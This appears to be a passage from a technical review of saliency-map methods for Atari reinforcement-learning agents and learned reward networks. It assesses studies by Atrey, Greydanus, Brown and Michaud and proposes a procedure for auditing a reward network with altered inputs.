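Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The scores therefore cannot guarantee anything better than guessing.

Two networks can give a pixel the same integrated gradients score but respond differently when the pixel changes slightly. Suppose the input is a single pixel with brightness x = 0.8 and the baseline is black (x = 0). One network returns min(1, 2x), and the other returns 1.25x. Both return 0 for the baseline and 1 for the input, so integrated gradients gives the pixel a score of 1 in both. But if the brightness changes by up to 0.1 either way, the first network's output stays at 1, while the second network's output changes by up to 0.125. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can construct such a pair for any score and any two behaviours near the input.

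The proof requires that the baseline lie at least partly outside the range of changes in question, and that the family of possible networks be rich enough to contain the constructed examples, which is true for networks of reasonable size. The result is about the worst case, so it does not show that training produces networks like the constructed examples. It also does not cover plain gradients, blur maps, SmoothGrad or LIME. For small enough changes, the paper proves that the plain gradient answers the question perfectly, which follows from the definition of a derivative.

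In tests on trained networks, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on simple tabular data. On three sets of small images, all the methods performed close to guessing, including those the theorem doesn't cover. The image tests changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, and a single pixel seldom matters much to a classifier, so the results are weaker evidence about whole objects.

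A score near zero on the displayed points therefore does not show that the reward network ignores them. The theorem does not rule out one useful case. If the baseline is the same frame with one object removed, completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the change in reward caused by removing it. But a researcher could get the same number by running the network on the two frames.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query in general. If the output can change by at most L per unit of change in the feature, and the researcher tries n random changes within a range δ, the probability of detecting an effect of size ε is

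1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries have a 92% chance of finding the effect. If L is 10, the same chance takes about 60 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary together, and the paper's example with ten pixels needs about 20,000. That takes about a minute for an Atari network, but L is usually unknown for a trained network.

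### Networks with a planted cue

When the correct saliency map is unknown, researchers can also train a network to rely on pixels they have chosen. Greydanus and colleagues did this in three Atari games. They took a strong agent, the expert, and encoded its most probable action as a pattern of bright and dark pixels at the top of each frame. They then trained new agents by supervised learning to copy the expert, whose action these agents could read from the pattern. Control agents saw random values in those pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself.

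All the agents scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The blur maps differed clearly in all three games, and the maps of the agents with real hints highlighted the hint pixels. This is better evidence for the blur method than its insertion scores, because the researchers had good reason to know what the maps should show. But the test was very easy, because the hints contained the whole answer, were separate from the rest of the game, and were small, which suits the blur.

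They then tested whether the maps helped people. Thirty-one students watched videos of two Breakout agents, one with real hints and one control, first without maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, the students said which agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| The agent with real hints | 15 | 8 |
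| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

With the maps, 21 students also said that the agent with real hints relied mainly on the hint pixels, whereas 21 had said it relied on the ball before seeing them. The maps probably did help, but every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may come from watching a second time. Eight of the 31 students still chose the wrong agent with the maps on the screen.

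A cue that nobody suspects is harder to detect in a reward network. The students had only two agents to compare, and one agent's map had a bright patch where nothing happens in the game. A reward network might instead respond to something that overlaps with what it should use, such as the colour of the bricks or the overall brightness of the screen. Its map would then be bright in a sensible place, or faint everywhere, and a viewer would have no reason to look further.

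The experimental design of Greydanus and colleagues carries over to a reward network with little change. A researcher can add a small patch to each training frame whose brightness encodes the true reward, train one network on these frames, and train a control network on frames where the brightness is random. To confirm that the first network uses the cue, the researcher can scramble the patch in new frames before looking at any saliency map, which should ruin the network's predictions. Repeating the test with a large, dim patch or a tint over the whole screen would show which cues the saliency method misses. This requires extra training runs, but it tests the method on the same kind of input and architecture as the network of interest.

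### Whether a map should fall on objects

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares saliency methods by how much of each map's relevance falls on the objects in the game. The comparison used a custom version of Pong, with 50 agents for each of three sets of rules. Gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps all put more than 60% of their relevance on the background. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it among the units of each layer so that the total stays the same. LRP put the largest share of relevance on objects, which the paper treats as support for using it as the main method.

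A saliency map can place much of its relevance on the background even when the network relies on the objects. A blur map marks a two-pixel-wide ball with a spot 12 pixels wide, which covers about 110 pixels, only four of them on the ball. Even if a network responded only to the ball, nearly all the relevance in its blur map would fall on the background. Some of the background, such as a gap in the Breakout wall, may also matter to the network. The share on the background depends on how much of the screen the objects cover. If they cover 5% of it, a map with 40% of its relevance on them is eight times brighter there than if the relevance were spread evenly.

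Landing on objects does not show that a map is faithful either. An edge detector would do well on this measure without using the network. On a black background, gradient times input puts all the relevance on the objects because black pixels score zero. Tomsett and colleagues note that one version of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input under certain conditions. Object size also affects the result. *Attention Trajectories* reports that doubling the size of the ball substantially raised its share of the relevance in untrained agents, so learning cannot explain the increase.

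The same paper contains a better test, which compares the maps with the agents' behaviour. In Breakout, two algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, produced agents with about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, while two others, A2C and PPO, had about 20%. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in score,

Δr = (r_perturbed − r_unaltered) / r_unaltered

where r is the average over ten games. For DQN and QR-DQN it approached −1, a near-total collapse, and for A2C and PPO it stayed close to 0. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display had no measurable effect on any of them. All four saliency methods agreed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks, including the three that put most of their relevance on the background in Pong.

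In the custom Pong, gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps gave the agent's own displayed score considerably more relevance than LRP did. *Attention Trajectories* suggests that relevance belonging to the paddle blurs onto the score digits when the paddle is near the top of the screen. But the agents may have responded to the digits, in which case LRP missed a spurious cue that the other maps found. Changing only the digits while the agents play would show which explanation is right.

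## Turning a map into a claim that can be tested: the evidence from Atari agents

People can misread a saliency map even when it depends on what the network learned and marks pixels that affect the network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how people interpret saliency maps of Atari agents. They collected conclusions that researchers had drawn from saliency maps, proposed a way to test such conclusions, and applied it to three of their own conclusions. The networks they studied choose actions and estimate future reward, but none is a reward network.

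### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the original work on gradient, perturbation, object or attention maps. An object map shows how much the network's output changes when each whole object is covered in turn. An attention map shows the weights that some agents compute for each part of the screen as they play. They found 11 papers that used maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total.

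| Kind of map | Claims backed by an experiment | Claims that offer an explanation | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Perturbation | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Gradient | 0 | 19 | 21 |
| Attention | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| All four kinds | 3 | 40 | 46 |

All 46 claims are based on the assumption that the agent is focusing on the bright areas. Forty also include an explanation of what the agent does with those areas, for example that a Breakout agent has learned that shooting through a tunnel is a good strategy.

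Two of the three experiments come from Annasamy and Sycara's *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018). Their visualisations suggested that a Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training. The agent repeated the old route and left the pellet uneaten. They also turned the triangle of alien ships in Space Invaders upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, which had worked on the original triangle, and failed to clear the ships. In the third experiment, Rupprecht and co-workers suspected that their agent for the submarine game Seaquest had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They watched several games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. This supports their suspicion, although they did not change the game to test it.

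Of the 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues list in their appendix, 17 come from a single 2018 paper by Zhao Yang and co-workers. The three experiments come from two papers. So researchers tested 7% of the claims, and 2 of the 11 papers (18%) included a test. Both figures are low, but the second probably describes researchers' behavior more fairly.

### Claims that no result could contradict

Atrey and colleagues found many of the claims subjective. A saliency method doesn't define or measure "aiming", so whether a Breakout agent aims at a tunnel depends on the viewer's judgment. They also found some claims unfalsifiable, meaning no experiment could show them to be wrong. Their example is the claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it.

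They attribute part of this to researchers' expectations. People learn a video game by sorting what they see into types of objects and guessing what causes what. A researcher who sees bright patches on the ball, the paddle and a gap in the wall therefore tends to assume that the network represents a ball, a paddle and a tunnel, and that the patches together reflect a plan.

The diver claim can be made testable by rewording it. A researcher could put a diver and an enemy in the same place in turn and count how often the agent fires. If it fires equally often at both, it treats them alike, and if it fires much less at the diver, the original claim was wrong. Other claims in the survey could be tested as written. Greydanus and colleagues wrote that their Pong agent paid attention to very little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. A researcher could test that by moving the ball and checking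 whether the agent's action changes, but the survey records no such experiment.

### A template with three parts

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

The claim has the form "X is salient, so the agent has learned R, resulting in B." X is a set of things a person can name in the frame, R is what the network supposedly detects, and B is what the agent does over many frames. For Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, resulting in it moving the paddle to hit the ball towards that tunnel.

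The test relies on a trained network no longer changing. If the network has learned to detect tunnels, it should detect them wherever they are, and the map should stay about as bright on a tunnel when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues measure this brightness as the average saliency inside a box drawn around the object.

A reward network has no behaviour, so B has to be a change in its output. The Breakout claim might become that the gap is salient, so the network has learned to detect a partly complete tunnel, and filling the gap, wherever it is, will lower the predicted reward. This is easier to test than a claim about an agent, because a researcher only has to run the network on two versions of a frame, without playing the game.

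The template has a weakness that matters for the case studies. It combines claims about the map, the network and behaviour, so a failed prediction does not by itself show which claim was wrong.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues object that the experiment behind a blur map is the wrong one for testing claims about tunnels or enemies. The game never draws the blurred frames, and changing some pixels does not necessarily change any concept a person would name. They therefore sort interventions by what each one alters.

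| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays | Stays | Adding noise too faint for people to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays | Mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

The term "fat-hand" comes from causal inference research, where it describes an experimenter who tries to change one thing and accidentally changes another. Most saliency maps rely on distortions. To test an interpretation of a map, a researcher needs a semantics-preserving change.

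The same change can preserve one concept and destroy another. Sliding the bricks sideways keeps "a gap in the wall" intact, but it destroys "a gap directly above the ball". A researcher must therefore choose the concept before choosing the change.

Making these changes requires access to the game's internal state. The usual Atari software emulates the original console, whose games store their state in 1,024 bits of unlabelled memory. In *ToyBox*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rewrote some of the games so that a researcher can pause one, move a brick or an enemy, and let the game draw the new screen and continue. Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders were available by 2019. The copies are not exact, but in *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) trained 30 agents per game on both versions and found similar performance in Breakout and Amidar.

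ToyBox is convenient but not always necessary. Atrey and colleagues note that a researcher could make every change in their Breakout study by editing the pixels. If a network takes four stacked frames, the edit has to be consistent across all four. Mirroring a Breakout frame also means mirroring the ball's direction of travel.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

For the case studies, Atrey and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. They watched gameplay overlaid with saliency maps and picked three patterns that seemed unusual, interesting or already popular in the literature.

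One was tunnelling, in which a Breakout player clears a column of bricks and sends the ball through the gap, where it can bounce along the ceiling and destroy many bricks quickly. In one frame, the saliency map was bright on such a gap, and the obvious reading is that the agent aims at tunnels.

They mirrored the brick pattern from left to right and left everything else in place, and the bright patch did not follow the gap. They then mirrored the ball and paddle too, which keeps the relative positions of all three, and the pattern still did not carry over. Sliding the bricks sideways gave a similar result. The gap dimmed when the bricks moved left and brightened when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right in that frame, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and the saliency still did not match.

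"Exploratory Not Explanatory" concludes that location confounded the relationship between the formation of a tunnel and the brightness on it, meaning that the tunnel was bright partly because of where it was.

### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player walks along the lines of a grid, earns points for each new segment, and dies on touching an enemy. The agent's saliency maps were often as bright on the displayed score as on the player. Atrey and colleagues considered that the agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or that it might be using the score as an index into a memorised sequence of moves, since the game runs the same way every time. They combined these into the hypothesis that the agent uses the score as a guide for traversing the board.

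They changed the displayed score in four ways, ran 50 samples of each for 1,000 time steps, and recorded the agent's return and the average saliency in a 25 × 15 pixel box around the score. The returns fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency followed nearly the same course as in the unaltered game. They then calculated the correlations between the change in return and the change in saliency over time, which are shown in the table.

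| Change to the displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Atrey and colleagues call the agent's behaviour "underdetermined by salience". The correlations are weak, and the largest, 0.286, accounts for only about 8% of the variation. They write that only one of the four object-map correlations was statistically significant, but the p-values in their appendix are below 0.001 for three of them. Neither count is strong evidence, because consecutive time steps of a game resemble each other, which makes p-values too small. When an agent died, the researchers also set its saliency to zero for the remaining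 steps and kept its last reward, which alone would tend to create a positive correlation.

Saliency can stay the same while a network's behaviour changes. Suppose a network's output is +1 when the last digit of the score is even, −1 when it is odd, and 0 when the digit is blurred. The blur method gives ½(1 − 0)² = 0.5 for an even digit and ½(−1 − 0)² = 0.5 for an odd one. The map is equally bright in every frame, even though the output flips whenever the digit switches between even and odd. It shows that the digit matters, but not how the digit affects the output. Because a reward network has a single output, a researcher can keep the sign of the difference, which would distinguish the two cases here.

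The results therefore support the saliency maps on one point, that the network depended on the score digits. Changing only the score lowered the agent's returns, so someone who took the bright patch as a warning of a spurious cue would have been right.

How the agent uses the digits is less clear. All four changes produce combinations of score and board that never occurred in training, and agents can perform badly on any such combination. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) filled in one line segment of an Amidar board before the game began. This put the player slightly closer to finishing the level, but the DQN agent earned about a tenth of its usual reward. A more specific test of the memorised sequence would show the agent the board from step 200 with the score it normally has at step 400. If the agent uses the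 score as an index into the sequence, it should make its usual move for step 400.

### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues noticed that enemies close to the player looked brighter in the Amidar maps. They hypothesized that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoided collisions. They recorded each of the five enemies' object saliency and distance from the player over 1,000 frames. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured the saliency again.

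For object maps, the slopes of saliency against distance ranged from −0.008 to 0.004 in ordinary play and from −0.033 to 0.013 after the researchers moved the enemies. The correlations are easier to interpret because, unlike the slopes, they don't depend on the units of saliency. The correlations would be negative if nearer enemies were brighter on the maps.

| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
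|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because its reported p-value is 0.35, which a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames could not produce.)

Atrey and colleagues conclude that an enemy's distance and its brightness on the map are not correlated, and that observers had imagined the pattern. That is roughly right for the object maps, apart from enemy 4, but not for the blur maps, where all five correlations in ordinary play are negative and have p-values below 0.00000001. A person watching the blur maps would have seen a real but weak pattern. It mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies themselves, so distance was probably not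 what made the enemies bright. The blur maps illustrate their argument better than the example they give, because the pattern was real and the misreading could be detected only by intervening.

However, the evidence after moving the enemies is limited. Judging by the p-values, there were only about 100 to 150 measurements for each of enemies 2 to 5. With that many, a true correlation of −0.2 would fail to reach significance about four times in ten. For enemy 1, which had more measurements, a correlation of −0.126 remained. The gradient-map results provide no usable evidence, because every slope, correlation and p-value after the move is exactly zero. A slope of zero can't have a p-value of zero, so probably either the calculation went wrong or the saliency never varied.

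These measurements do not cover the last part of the hypothesis, that the agent avoids enemies, but Tosch and colleagues had tested it directly. In the ordinary game each enemy follows a fixed path, so they replaced the paths with three other kinds of movement, including enemies that chase the player on sight, and in some tests started the enemies close to the player. The agent survived longer than expected, but only by using up its jumps, which let it pass over enemies. Without the jump button, the player died quickly against every unfamiliar kind of movement. They concluded that the agents may have memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies. This would fit the near-zero correlations, because an agent that knows the paths has little reason to respond more strongly to a near enemy than to a far one.

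### A correct map of an uneven network

Atrey and colleagues conclude from the case studies that saliency maps cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships between concepts and behaviour. In the Breakout study, they reason that if the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the map should be equally bright on a tunnel wherever it is. The brightness varied, so the map does not show that the agent aims at tunnels.

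This is sound, but it doesn't show that the map was wrong about the network. Suppose a network returns

R = 2g₁ + 0.1g₂

where g₁ is 1 if there is a gap on the right of the wall and g₂ is 1 if there is a gap on the left. Filling the gap on the right lowers the output by 2, and filling the gap on the left lowers it by 0.1. A map that measures these drops will be bright on the right-hand gap and nearly dark on the left-hand one, and it will be correct in both cases. What fails is the sentence "the network rewards gaps", because the network rewards one gap much more than the other.

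Atari agents do seem to behave like this. Foley and colleagues trained two Breakout agents with PPO and gave them boards in which one column had a single brick left, so that one hit would complete a tunnel. They tested every brick in the wall 30 times. Neither agent could finish a tunnel quickly in every column. Whatever the board looked like, the agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right, and the one trained for 50 million steps preferred the centre column. Some bricks took a median of 17 steps to hit and others 400. Even so, the second agent averaged 777 points in the ordinary game, close to the maximum of 864.

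Atrey and colleagues assume that learned policies should not change when a researcher rearranges the game in a way that preserves its meaning. That is a reasonable thing to want from an agent, but Foley, Witty and their colleagues found agents that lacked it. (David Jensen is a co-author of all these papers, so they are not fully independent of one another.)

Atrey and colleagues use the changed maps as evidence that the agent doesn't aim at all tunnels. There is also some tension in this argument, because a change in the maps is evidence about the agent only if the maps are faithful to the network.

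To test whether a map is inaccurate or has been misread, a researcher could fill in the gap at each of its positions, record how much the network's output changes, and compare that change with the map's brightness there. If the two are correlated, the map is faithful and the human summary is too simple. Otherwise, the map is inaccurate. The case studies don't include this comparison, and the tunnel tests by Foley and colleagues used different agents. For a reward network, it would require running the network twice for each position.

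### What "exploratory, not explanatory" follows from

Atrey and colleagues recommend treating saliency maps as "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool". They argue that a map can suggest a hypothesis, but that the hypothesis needs support from an experiment or another kind of explanation before anyone accepts it.

In each case study, a natural reading of a saliency map either failed its test or turned out to be one of several that fitted equally well. One failure is enough to show that a convincing map does not guarantee its reading, but three hand-picked examples from two games can't show how often readings fail. The researchers say they care more about the method of testing than about these particular agents.

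The studies did not measure whether the maps misrepresent the network, so the slogan doesn't rest on a finding that they do. It also doesn't mean that researchers can ignore a bright patch until someone has explained it. The bright score in Amidar was a correct warning, and the right response was to change the score.

The idea that saliency maps are useful for exploration is mostly an assumption. A map that ignores the learned weights would be as bad at suggesting hypotheses as at confirming them, so even exploratory use depends on the randomisation test and some measure of fidelity. The template also can't catch a feature that the network relies on but the map leaves out, because people write hypotheses only about what they see, as they did for all 46 claims.

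Much of the support for using saliency maps in exploratory analysis therefore comes from experiments with a known answer, such as the one in which Greydanus and colleagues added hint pixels to their agents' frames.

### Taking the human eye out of the test

Huber and colleagues object that Atrey and colleagues' method relies on people inspecting saliency maps twice, first to form a hypothesis and then to verify it. They present their own benchmark, which uses automatic insertion and randomisation tests, as the first computational evaluation of the fidelity of different saliency maps for agents.

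The objection is right about forming hypotheses but overstated for the verification in the two Amidar studies, where software averaged the saliency inside boxes and computed correlations. People still chose the objects, the boxes and the expected result. The insertion test avoids those choices, but only because it doesn't use concepts. It can show that the pixels around a gap affect the output, but not whether the network responds to gaps, to dark patches or to that part of the screen.

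*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims to turn saliency maps from a mainly exploratory tool into "a more systematic instrument". It cites the survey's 7% figure as part of its motivation. It adds up the saliency on each labelled object over a fixed set of 50 frames, rather than examining single maps, and repeats this throughout training for many agents. It then compares agents trained under different conditions, checks the result with other saliency methods, and tests the agents' behaviour.

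Because the frames stay the same, any change in the totals during training must come from the network's weights. This is a good answer to the worry that maps only trace edges, since the edges never change. The method works like a randomisation test, but it compares networks from successive stages of training instead of scrambled ones, and it has the same limit. The paper acknowledges that attention profiles alone cannot establish whether the policy uses the features that receive attention.

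The behavioural tests therefore matter most. In one, the researchers trained agents on versions of Pong, including one with a second ball that earned nothing and another that gave points for hitting it. They then gave 20 agents per version 100 trials in which the agent could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Agents trained with the unrewarded second ball still gave it some saliency and sometimes went after it.

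This is weaker support for the maps than it seems, because the reward could explain both results. An agent that earns points from a ball will chase it, and its network will respond to it, whether or not the map adds any information. The unrewarded ball is better evidence, since the reward gave no reason to expect either the saliency or the chasing. The change of brick colour in Breakout is stronger still, because the researchers altered the feature itself and performance collapsed only in the agents with high saliency on the bricks.

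This is the kind of test Atrey and colleagues asked for, run on 10 agents per algorithm. The 2025 paper is therefore mostly consistent with the slogan. Its maps become systematic because they are paired with experiments, and the automatic totals make it practical to choose those experiments from hundreds of maps instead of a few frames.

The totals count only objects that someone labelled beforehand, so they would not show that a network relied on the tint of the screen or on a gap between bricks. *Attention Trajectories* also notes that relations such as distance and speed are difficult to label, and the enemy hypothesis in Amidar was about distance. An unknown reward network may rely on a cue that nobody thought of, so someone still has to look at the whole map.

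## Testing what a map suggests about a reward network

Most researchers who published saliency maps of Atari agents never tested their interpretations of them. Brown and colleagues did not either when they published maps of their eight Atari reward networks in 2019. A year later, Michaud and colleagues tested theirs with a small set of altered inputs.

### Maps of rewards learned from ranked play

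The pictures that Brown and colleagues call attention maps are perturbation maps, and their networks have no attention mechanism. They adapted the method of Greydanus and colleagues by covering parts of the frame instead of blurring them. They placed a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the game's background colour over one frame, ran the network again and recorded the absolute change in the predicted reward. They repeated this at every position on each of the four stacked frames. Each pixel's brightness is the sum of the changes from all the patches that covered it. A patch has 82 × 82 = 6,724 positions on an 84 × 84 frame, so one stack takes about 26,900 runs of the network.

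For each game, the researchers searched recorded play for the stacks of frames with the highest and lowest predicted reward, and made saliency maps for both. The table shows seven of the eight games, leaving out Hero, whose highest-scoring frame they found difficult to interpret.

| Game | Highest predicted reward | Lowest predicted reward | Bright areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Player destroys an enemy ship | Enemy shot destroys the player's ship | Enemy ships and shots |
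| Breakout | Many bricks gone, ball about to hit another | No bricks gone | Bricks, with some brightness on the ball and paddle in the highest frame |
| Enduro | Player's car overtakes another | Player's car falls behind | Cars and odometer, and the roadside in the highest frame |
| Pong | Not described | Not described | Ball, with some brightness on the paddles |
| Q\*bert | Second level, where the stairs change colour | Hard to interpret | Various stairs |
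| Seaquest | Submarine with no threat nearby | Enemy about to hit the submarine | Nearby enemies and the submarine |
| Space Invaders | All aliens destroyed, barriers intact | Start of the game, all aliens alive | Barriers, and also aliens in the lowest frame |

The paper concludes that the maps suggest the networks "are learning relevant features of the reward function". It reports no randomisation test, no fidelity test and no altered frames, so the conclusion rests on looking at 16 stacks.

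The learned rewards were tested by comparing the network's predicted total with the true score for recorded games, including games with much higher scores than those in the training data. The two agreed well in five games and less well in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. A reader could not have identified the three weaker games from the maps. Pong's map highlights the ball and the paddles, as it should, but the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. All the Pong recordings used for training were defeats, the narrowest by six points. A player who loses more slowly plays a longer game, so the higher-ranked recordings were probably longer. A map that is bright on the ball is equally consistent with a reward for keeping the ball in play and a reward for winning points.

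The fill colour and the use of absolute values also limit what the maps can show. Covering a Breakout brick with the background colour produces nearly the same frame as destroying it with the ball. If the network rewards a thinner wall, as the two extreme frames suggest, covering a brick should raise the network's output. The maps can't show whether the output rose because they record only the absolute value of the change, although keeping the sign would have required no extra computation.

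The other limit appears in Space Invaders. The highest-scoring frame contains no aliens and the lowest-scoring frame contains all of them, so the aliens' absence is the most likely reason for the high prediction. The map cannot show this, because covering empty background with the background colour changes nothing. It can only mark what is left on the screen, and a reader who took it literally would conclude that the network rewards barriers. Pasting an alien into the frame and running the network again would test whether the absence of aliens raises the prediction. The network was also extrapolating on this frame, because none of the training recordings showed a player destroying all the aliens.

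Before training, Brown and colleagues hid not only the score and the number of lives but also the following displays:

- the sector number and the count of remaining enemies in Beam Rider
- the diver count and the oxygen meter in Seaquest
- the power level and the inventory in Hero
- the lower half of the dashboard in Enduro, which shows the car's position in the race

The Enduro odometer stayed visible, and both Enduro maps have some brightness on it. An agent earns points in Enduro by overtaking, and distance driven correlates with overtaking but doesn't cause it, so the odometer may be a spurious cue. Freezing its digits in recorded frames would show how much the network's prediction depends on them. The captions mention the odometer, but the paper does not investigate it further.

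### A grid-world reward for the absence of a goal

Michaud and colleagues recorded an expert policy and fitted each reward network to the true reward by regression. They expected this to give more accurate rewards than learning from noisy human judgements, which would make any fault more striking.

Their first environment, CoinFlipGoal, is an 11 × 11 greyscale grid with an agent and one goal block. At the start of each episode, the block appears at random in the top left or the bottom right. The agent receives 1 when it covers the block, and 0 otherwise. To apply this rule, a network of the form R(s, s') needs both observations, because s shows where the block is and s' shows whether the agent has covered it.

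Gradient maps of six transitions showed that the network was far more sensitive to s' than to s, so it seemed not to be using the true rule. The researchers conjectured that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in s', and 1 otherwise. The two rules give the same output throughout CoinFlipGoal because there is only one goal block, and it disappears only when the agent covers it.

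This conjecture does not follow from the map alone, because other rules also use only s'. One such rule is "output 1 if the agent stands in one of the two goal positions", which an expert's play would rarely contradict. To test their conjecture, the researchers made three transitions by hand and ran the network on them.

| Handmade transition | True rule | Conjectured rule | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
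| No goal block | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent has just reached one | 1 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | 0 | Large negative number |

The transition with two blocks is the most informative. The agent covers one block, so s' shows an agent and one visible block, much like an ordinary training frame. The agent's success can be seen from s, which shows a block where the agent now stands. An output near 0 means that the network ignored this information. The gradient map could not have established that, because a network with a saturated output can have a near-zero gradient for an input that it uses. An output near 0 also rules out the explanation based on the agent's position, which predicts 1.

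The transition with many blocks contradicts the conjecture as written, which allows only 0 and 1. Michaud and colleagues accordingly describe the network as giving negative reward when goal blocks are present. They also tested it on the TwoGoals environment, which has a block in each of the two usual positions. The network returned about 0 when the agent was on one block, leaving only the other visible, and slightly negative values when both were visible. The output is therefore about 1 with no visible block, 0 with one, slightly below 0 with two in the usual positions and far below 0 with many, so blocks elsewhere on the board must also count.

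This is a convincing diagnosis of one network, though three transitions are a small sample. A simple extra check would be to replace s with an unrelated frame while keeping s' fixed. If the network ignores s, its output should barely change.

### The score display in Breakout and Seaquest

For the Atari networks, the true reward was 1 when the player scored a point and 0 otherwise, and Michaud and colleagues left the score on the screen. In blur maps of the Breakout network, the ball was the most consistently bright region. They found this sensible, because a network can safely predict 0 while the ball is far from the bricks and should predict 1 when it is close and moving towards them. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers, the brightest region was the score display.

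When the score display updates explains the difference. In Breakout, the displayed score changes one step after the agent receives the reward, so the newest frame in the network's input still shows the old score. In Seaquest, the display changes in the same step as the reward. A Seaquest network can therefore predict the reward by detecting that the score's pixels changed, without reading the digits or learning anything else about the game.

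They then ran both networks, which had been trained with the score visible, on frames without it. The Breakout network still returned 0 and 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest network's output became far noisier. As with the Amidar agents, a bright score display in the saliency map correctly indicated that the network relied on the score. They recommend removing the score when testing reward learning on Atari games, because leaving it in may make the problem much easier than it would be in real life.

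In Breakout, the removal test shows that the network doesn't need the score, but it doesn't test the claim about the ball. A direct test would take a stack of frames in which the ball approaches the bricks and redraw only the ball, so that it moves away. If the claim is right, the output should fall from about 1 to about 0.

In Seaquest, the test shows that the network depends on the score display, but it doesn't confirm that the network only detects changes in the digits. If that were all it detected, its output should have stayed near 0 when the digits were removed. The noise in the output suggests that the network also uses something else in the frame, or that it responds erratically to the unfamiliar empty area where the score used to be.

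### A procedure for auditing a reward network

Michaud and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with altered inputs. An auditor could break this process into five steps.

1. **Map.** Make maps of several frames with high predictions and several with low ones, and keep the sign of each score.
2. **Written hypothesis.** Write a rule that turns an input into a number, such as "1 if the score's digits changed in the newest frame, otherwise 0". Write at least one rival rule that fits the ordinary frames equally well.
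3. **Predicted output.** Before running the network, write down what each rule predicts for each planned alteration and how large a miss is acceptable. The network's usual error on ordinary frames is a reasonable tolerance.
4. **Altered input.** Make the same change in a few dozen frames and keep it consistent across the stack. Include a control change of similar size that should not matter under any of the rules.
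5. **Verdict.** Reject the rules whose predictions missed. If the control change also moved the output, the network may be responding to the editing itself, and the test settles nothing. If every rule failed, write a new one and test it on fresh frames.

For a network trained on preferences, the predictions should be about differences between frames.

For the Seaquest network, the auditor could compare the rule about changing digits with the rule a designer would want, which detects the hit itself. The auditor could tell the two rules apart using four kinds of stack.

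| Stack | Prediction if the network detects changing digits | Prediction if it detects the hit |
|---|---|---|
| Real hit, digits change | 1 | 1 |
| Real hit, old digits pasted into the newest frame | 0 | 1 |
| No hit, new digits pasted into the newest frame | 1 | 0 |
| No hit, new digits pasted into all four frames | 0 | 0 |

The unaltered hit confirms that the network works normally. The stack with new digits in all four frames is the control. A large output for it would mean that the network responds to the number itself, which is inconsistent with both rules. These frames look more like the real game than frames with no score, so the results should be easier to interpret than those of the removal test.

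In this procedure, the map shows which parts of the input to investigate. This saves time, because altered inputs take effort to construct and there are too many possible alterations to try at random. The written rule is still necessary because many rules use the same pixels. The altered input is also necessary because the map describes the network's sensitivity only around existing frames, where competing rules often agree.

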